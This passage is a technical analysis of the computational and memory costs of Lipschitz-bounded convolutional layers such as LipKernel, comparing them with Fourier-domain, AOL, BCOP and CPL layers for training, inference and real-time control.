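Engineers call T, the matrix for the whole stacked image, a Toeplitz matrix because the same weights repeat along its diagonals. Storing all 4.3 billion of its entries in single precision would take 17 gigabytes, although at most 37.7 million of them are nonzero. Inserting T into the LMI for a fully connected layer would give an inequality with 131,072 rows.

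For a layer with a k × k kernel, c input channels and c output channels, the LMI with the realization by Pauli and colleagues has 2c(k − 1) rows for the states and 2c for the inputs and outputs, for a total of 2ck.

Because the image and the kernel are real, opposite frequencies have complex conjugate matrices, so only about half of the 1,024 Fourier matrices are needed. The usual Fourier transform for real data keeps 17 of the 32 columns of frequencies, which leaves 32 × 17 = 544 matrices.

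Doubling the image's side length quadruples the rows of T and almost quadruples the number of Fourier matrices, but the size of the layer LMI stays the same. A 5×5 kernel increases the LMI from 384 to 640 rows and leaves the other two sizes unchanged. Doubling the channels doubles the rows in all three forms, and the work on a dense matrix grows with the cube of its size.

For the SDP that certifies a trained network, the number of unknowns matters even more than the number of rows. Interior-point solvers, the most common kind, typically build a dense matrix with one row and one column per unknown. For this layer's 18,656 unknowns, this matrix takes 2.8 gigabytes in double precision. With 512 channels, there would be 1.18 million unknowns and the matrix would take 11 terabytes. Doubling the channels multiplies the memory by about 16 and the time by about 64. This helps explain why GLipSDP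 ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte laptop with modest image classifiers.

### What LipKernel computes at each training step

LipKernel avoids the SDP but has to build the kernel from its free variables at every step. For the example layer these are:

| Free variables | Size | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 64×64 | 4,096 |
| Z | 192×64 | 12,288 |
| H₁ and H₂ | 128×128 each | 32,768 |
| A₁₂ (kernel weights) | 128×128 | 16,384 |
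| B₁ (kernel weights) | 128×64 | 8,192 |
| δ, q and the bias | 64 each | 192 |
| Total | | 73,920 |

The kernel itself has 36,864 weights. Excluding the short vectors in the last row of the list, there are c²(3r² + 2r + 2) free variables, where r = k − 1, compared with c²(r + 1)² kernel weights. The ratio is 2 for a 3×3 kernel and 2.3 for a 5×5 kernel, and it stays below 3 for larger kernels. According to *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”*, Sandwich layers also have about twice as many parameters as most other layers of the same width.

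About a quarter of LipKernel's variables are redundant. H enters the formulas only through HᵀH, and a triangular H can produce every such product. Y enters only through Y − Yᵀ, so its entries on and below the diagonal can be set to zero. These two restrictions reduce the number of variables to 55,584 without excluding any kernel.

The expensive operations in each forward pass are:

- inverses of X_in and of I + M in the Cayley transform, both 64×64,
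- inverses of R₂, T₂, T₁ and F₁, all 128×128,
- a Cholesky factorization of the 64×64 matrix 2Γ − Ψ,
- a Cholesky factorization of the 192×192 matrix F₂ − F₁₂ᵀF₁⁻¹F₁₂.

These operations and the matrix products between them take roughly 175c³ multiplications, or 46 million, compared with 38 million for the convolution on a single image. The total grows as c³k³ and does not depend on the image size. Backpropagation through these operations increases the total by a constant factor.

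Only two of the 65 terms in the published sums for T₁ and T₂ are nonzero. A program that evaluates all 65 with ordinary matrix products does about 2,000c³ unnecessary multiplications, more than ten times as many as the rest of the construction requires. The number of terms increases with the number of channels, so the unnecessary work grows as c⁴. A program can avoid it by stopping after r terms.

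The orthogonal Fourier layer needs one matrix inverse and one matrix product per frequency. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) gives the leading term of the multiplication count as N²c³. The matrices are complex, and each complex multiplication takes four real ones, so the example layer needs about 1.1 billion real multiplications, about 25 times as many as LipKernel.

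### Why wide layers are the bottleneck

Image classifiers commonly double the number of channels whenever they halve the image's side length. Prach and colleagues use such a network. In their medium-sized version the first block has the example layer's dimensions, and the last block with 3×3 kernels has 512 channels on 4×4 images. The multiplications for one layer are approximately:

| | 64 channels, 32×32 | 512 channels, 4×4 |
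|---|---|---|
| Building the LipKernel kernel | 46 million | 23 billion |
| Building the Fourier matrices | 1.1 billion | 13 billion |
| 3×3 convolution, per image | 38 million | 38 million |
| Multiplication by finished Fourier matrices, per image | 9 million | 13 million |

A training step builds the kernel once and applies it to the whole batch. For a batch of 256 images, the convolutions in the early layer take 9.7 billion multiplications, and building the LipKernel kernel adds only half a per cent. The convolutions in the late layer also take 9.7 billion, but building the kernel takes more than twice as many. LipKernel also loses its advantage over the Fourier construction in the late layer, because symmetry leaves only 12 Fourier matrices for a 4×4 image. With 3×3 kernels, LipKernel starts to need fewer multiplications than the Fourier construction at an image size between 4×4 and 8×8.

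For wide layers, the number of channels is the bottleneck. Larger batches reduce the construction work per image but not the memory it needs. With 512 channels, LipKernel has 4.7 million free variables in one layer, and T₁, T₂ and their inverses each have more than a million entries. Automatic differentiation must keep many of these intermediate results until the backward pass.

The Fourier construction needs more memory than LipKernel in the early layers. Prach and colleagues estimate that it stores about 1.5N²c² intermediate values during training, or 6.3 million for the example layer. That figure stays the same when N halves and c doubles. LipKernel's intermediate matrices have hundreds of thousands of entries in the early layer and about 64 times as many in the late one.

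### Measured training costs

Pauli and colleagues report no training times, memory use or GPU measurements for LipKernel, and their paper on the one-dimensional version gives no training times either. The closest published measurements are those by Prach and colleagues, who compared seven other constructions on an A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. They gave each method the same training time instead of the same number of epochs. The following seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 come from the number of epochs that fit into two hours:

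| Method | 16 channels in the first block | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 8.6 | 9.0 | 14 | 37 |
| AOL | 8.6 | 9.4 | 20 | 87 |
| BCOP | 57 | 58 | 77 | 300 |
| Orthogonal, Fourier domain | 20 | 34 | 103 | 424 |

The Convex Potential Layer (CPL) is a residual layer that applies a convolution, an activation and the transposed convolution, then subtracts the scaled result from its input. It estimates the norm of its kernel with the power method, so its computation grows with the square of the number of channels, c², instead of c³.

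As with LipKernel, the number of multiplications needed to construct an AOL layer grows with c³ and does not depend on the image size. The leading term is c³k⁴, or 81c³ for a 3×3 kernel, about half of LipKernel's count. If multiplications determined training time, LipKernel would train somewhat more slowly than AOL. It would train much faster than the Fourier layer, except in networks dominated by wide layers on small images.

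BCOP shows why this prediction is uncertain. The leading terms of its count total about 36c³ for a 3×3 kernel when it uses three iterations to orthogonalize each matrix. That is less than half of AOL's count, yet BCOP's epochs took more than six times as long as AOL's in the smallest network. A graphics processor does many independent multiplications at once, but BCOP consists of many small steps, most of which can't start until earlier ones finish.

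LipKernel has to build its layers one after another, because each layer needs the gain matrix of the previous one. Most of its inverses and factorizations also depend on earlier results. The Fourier construction can invert all its matrices in parallel and build its layers independently. A deep LipKernel network could therefore train much more slowly than its multiplication count suggests.

Sandwich would have been the most informative comparison because it is also based on an LMI. Prach and colleagues left it out because its gradients almost vanished in their architecture. Their technical appendix reports a gradient norm of 0.18 at the last linear layer and about 0.0000003 at the first convolution. With gradients that small, the early layers barely learn, so measuring Sandwich's training time would be of little use. Pauli and colleagues trained LipKernel only in networks with four layers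 of weights, so their results do not show whether it avoids this problem in deep ones.

### Exporting the kernel

For the example layer, the final run of the construction for export takes 46 million multiplications and produces a 147-kilobyte kernel in single precision. Storing the certificate as well requires another 18,656 numbers for P, Λ and the output gain matrix if one uses their symmetry, or 149 kilobytes in double precision. The device that runs the network does not need to store these matrices.

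The orthogonal Fourier layer can also compute its matrices once and store them. The 544 complex matrices then take up 17.8 megabytes, about 120 times as much as the 3×3 kernel. Sandwich needs twice as much memory because it has two matrices per frequency. The ratio is lower for smaller images, and on 4×4 images the Fourier matrices take up less than three times as much memory as a 3×3 kernel with the same number of channels.

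### The published inference timings

Pauli and colleagues timed LipKernel, Sandwich and the orthogonal Fourier layer on a notebook with an i7 processor. They varied the number of channels, the image size and the kernel size, used random weights and averaged over ten initializations. LipKernel took from under 1 millisecond to around 100 milliseconds. The two Fourier layers, Sandwich and the orthogonal layer, took from around 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds, two to three orders of magnitude longer than LipKernel. The time for a convolution hardly depends on the values of its weights, so random weights are adequate for this comparison.

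Pauli and colleagues write that Sandwich layers need matrix inverses at inference when they run in the Fourier domain. But these inverses depend only on the weights, so a user can compute them once after training and reuse them for every image.

Building each Fourier matrix takes about 2c times as many multiplications as applying it to one image. For a single image and c = 64 channels, recomputing the matrices therefore accounts for more than 99 per cent of the arithmetic. If the matrices are cached, the layer needs 9 million multiplications plus the Fourier transforms of the image, which is less arithmetic than the ordinary 3×3 convolution.

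The cached layer is still slower in practice than an ordinary 3×3 convolution. When Prach and colleagues cached everything that did not depend on the input, the orthogonal Fourier layer ran as fast as CPL, which applies two convolutions. They suggest it was no faster because PyTorch has an especially fast algorithm for small kernels. Memory access also slows the layer. A processor that reads 20 gigabytes per second needs about 0.9 milliseconds to fetch the 17.8 megabytes of Fourier matrices, while the 3×3 kernel fits into the processor's fast local memory.

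These measurements suggest that caching would reduce LipKernel's advantage from a factor of hundreds to perhaps between two and ten. This estimate is rough because the cached timings come from a graphics processor and large batches, whereas Pauli and colleagues used a notebook and do not state the batch size. The estimate also makes it likely that their Fourier layers recomputed the inverses at each pass. Another possible cause of the factor of hundreds is direct convolution with the full-image kernel, which takes 4.3 billion multiplications for the example layer, 114 times as many as the 3×3 kernel.

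After training, LipKernel can run as an ordinary convolution, an advantage it shares with AOL and BCOP. Prach and colleagues found that neither AOL nor BCOP had any overhead over a standard convolution at inference. Inference speed is therefore no reason to prefer one of the three, and the choice depends on accuracy and the computation needed for training.

### Use in real-time control

Pauli and colleagues recommend LipKernel for robots, autonomous vehicles and other systems that must respond quickly. They illustrate its speed advantage with sample rates of 100 Hz and 0.1 Hz, or 10 milliseconds and 10 seconds per evaluation. This thousandfold ratio is at the upper end of the measured range. The largest LipKernel configurations took around 100 milliseconds, which permits only 10 Hz, and the Fourier layers would probably be much faster with caching. The published times are also averages, but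 the design of a controller with a fixed deadline must account for the longest time an evaluation can take on its own hardware.

Lipschitz-bounded networks have a much clearer advantage over randomized smoothing. Prach and colleagues note that smoothing can require up to 100,000 evaluations of the network for one input. At 1 millisecond each, these would take 100 seconds. Any Lipschitz-bounded network, including those in the Fourier domain, needs only one evaluation.

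One-dimensional state-space layers can process an endless signal and suit measurements that arrive one at a time. A layer with 64 channels and three taps needs only 12,288 multiplications for each new sample and can produce its output immediately. Processing samples as they arrive matters less for images, because a camera usually delivers a whole frame at once.

To be safe, a control loop must be stable as well as fast. A Lipschitz bound helps through the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability when the network's gain multiplied by the gain of the rest of the loop is less than 1. If the rest of the loop has a gain of 0.2, a network with ρ = 4 satisfies the condition, because the product is at most 0.8. With a camera in the loop, the gain of the rest of the loop includes the effect of the vehicle's movement on the pixel values. That gain may be very large, because a sharp edge that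 moves by one pixel can change some pixels from black to white.

Pauli and colleagues do not test LipKernel in a closed loop, so a designer still has to show that the bound is small enough for their loop.
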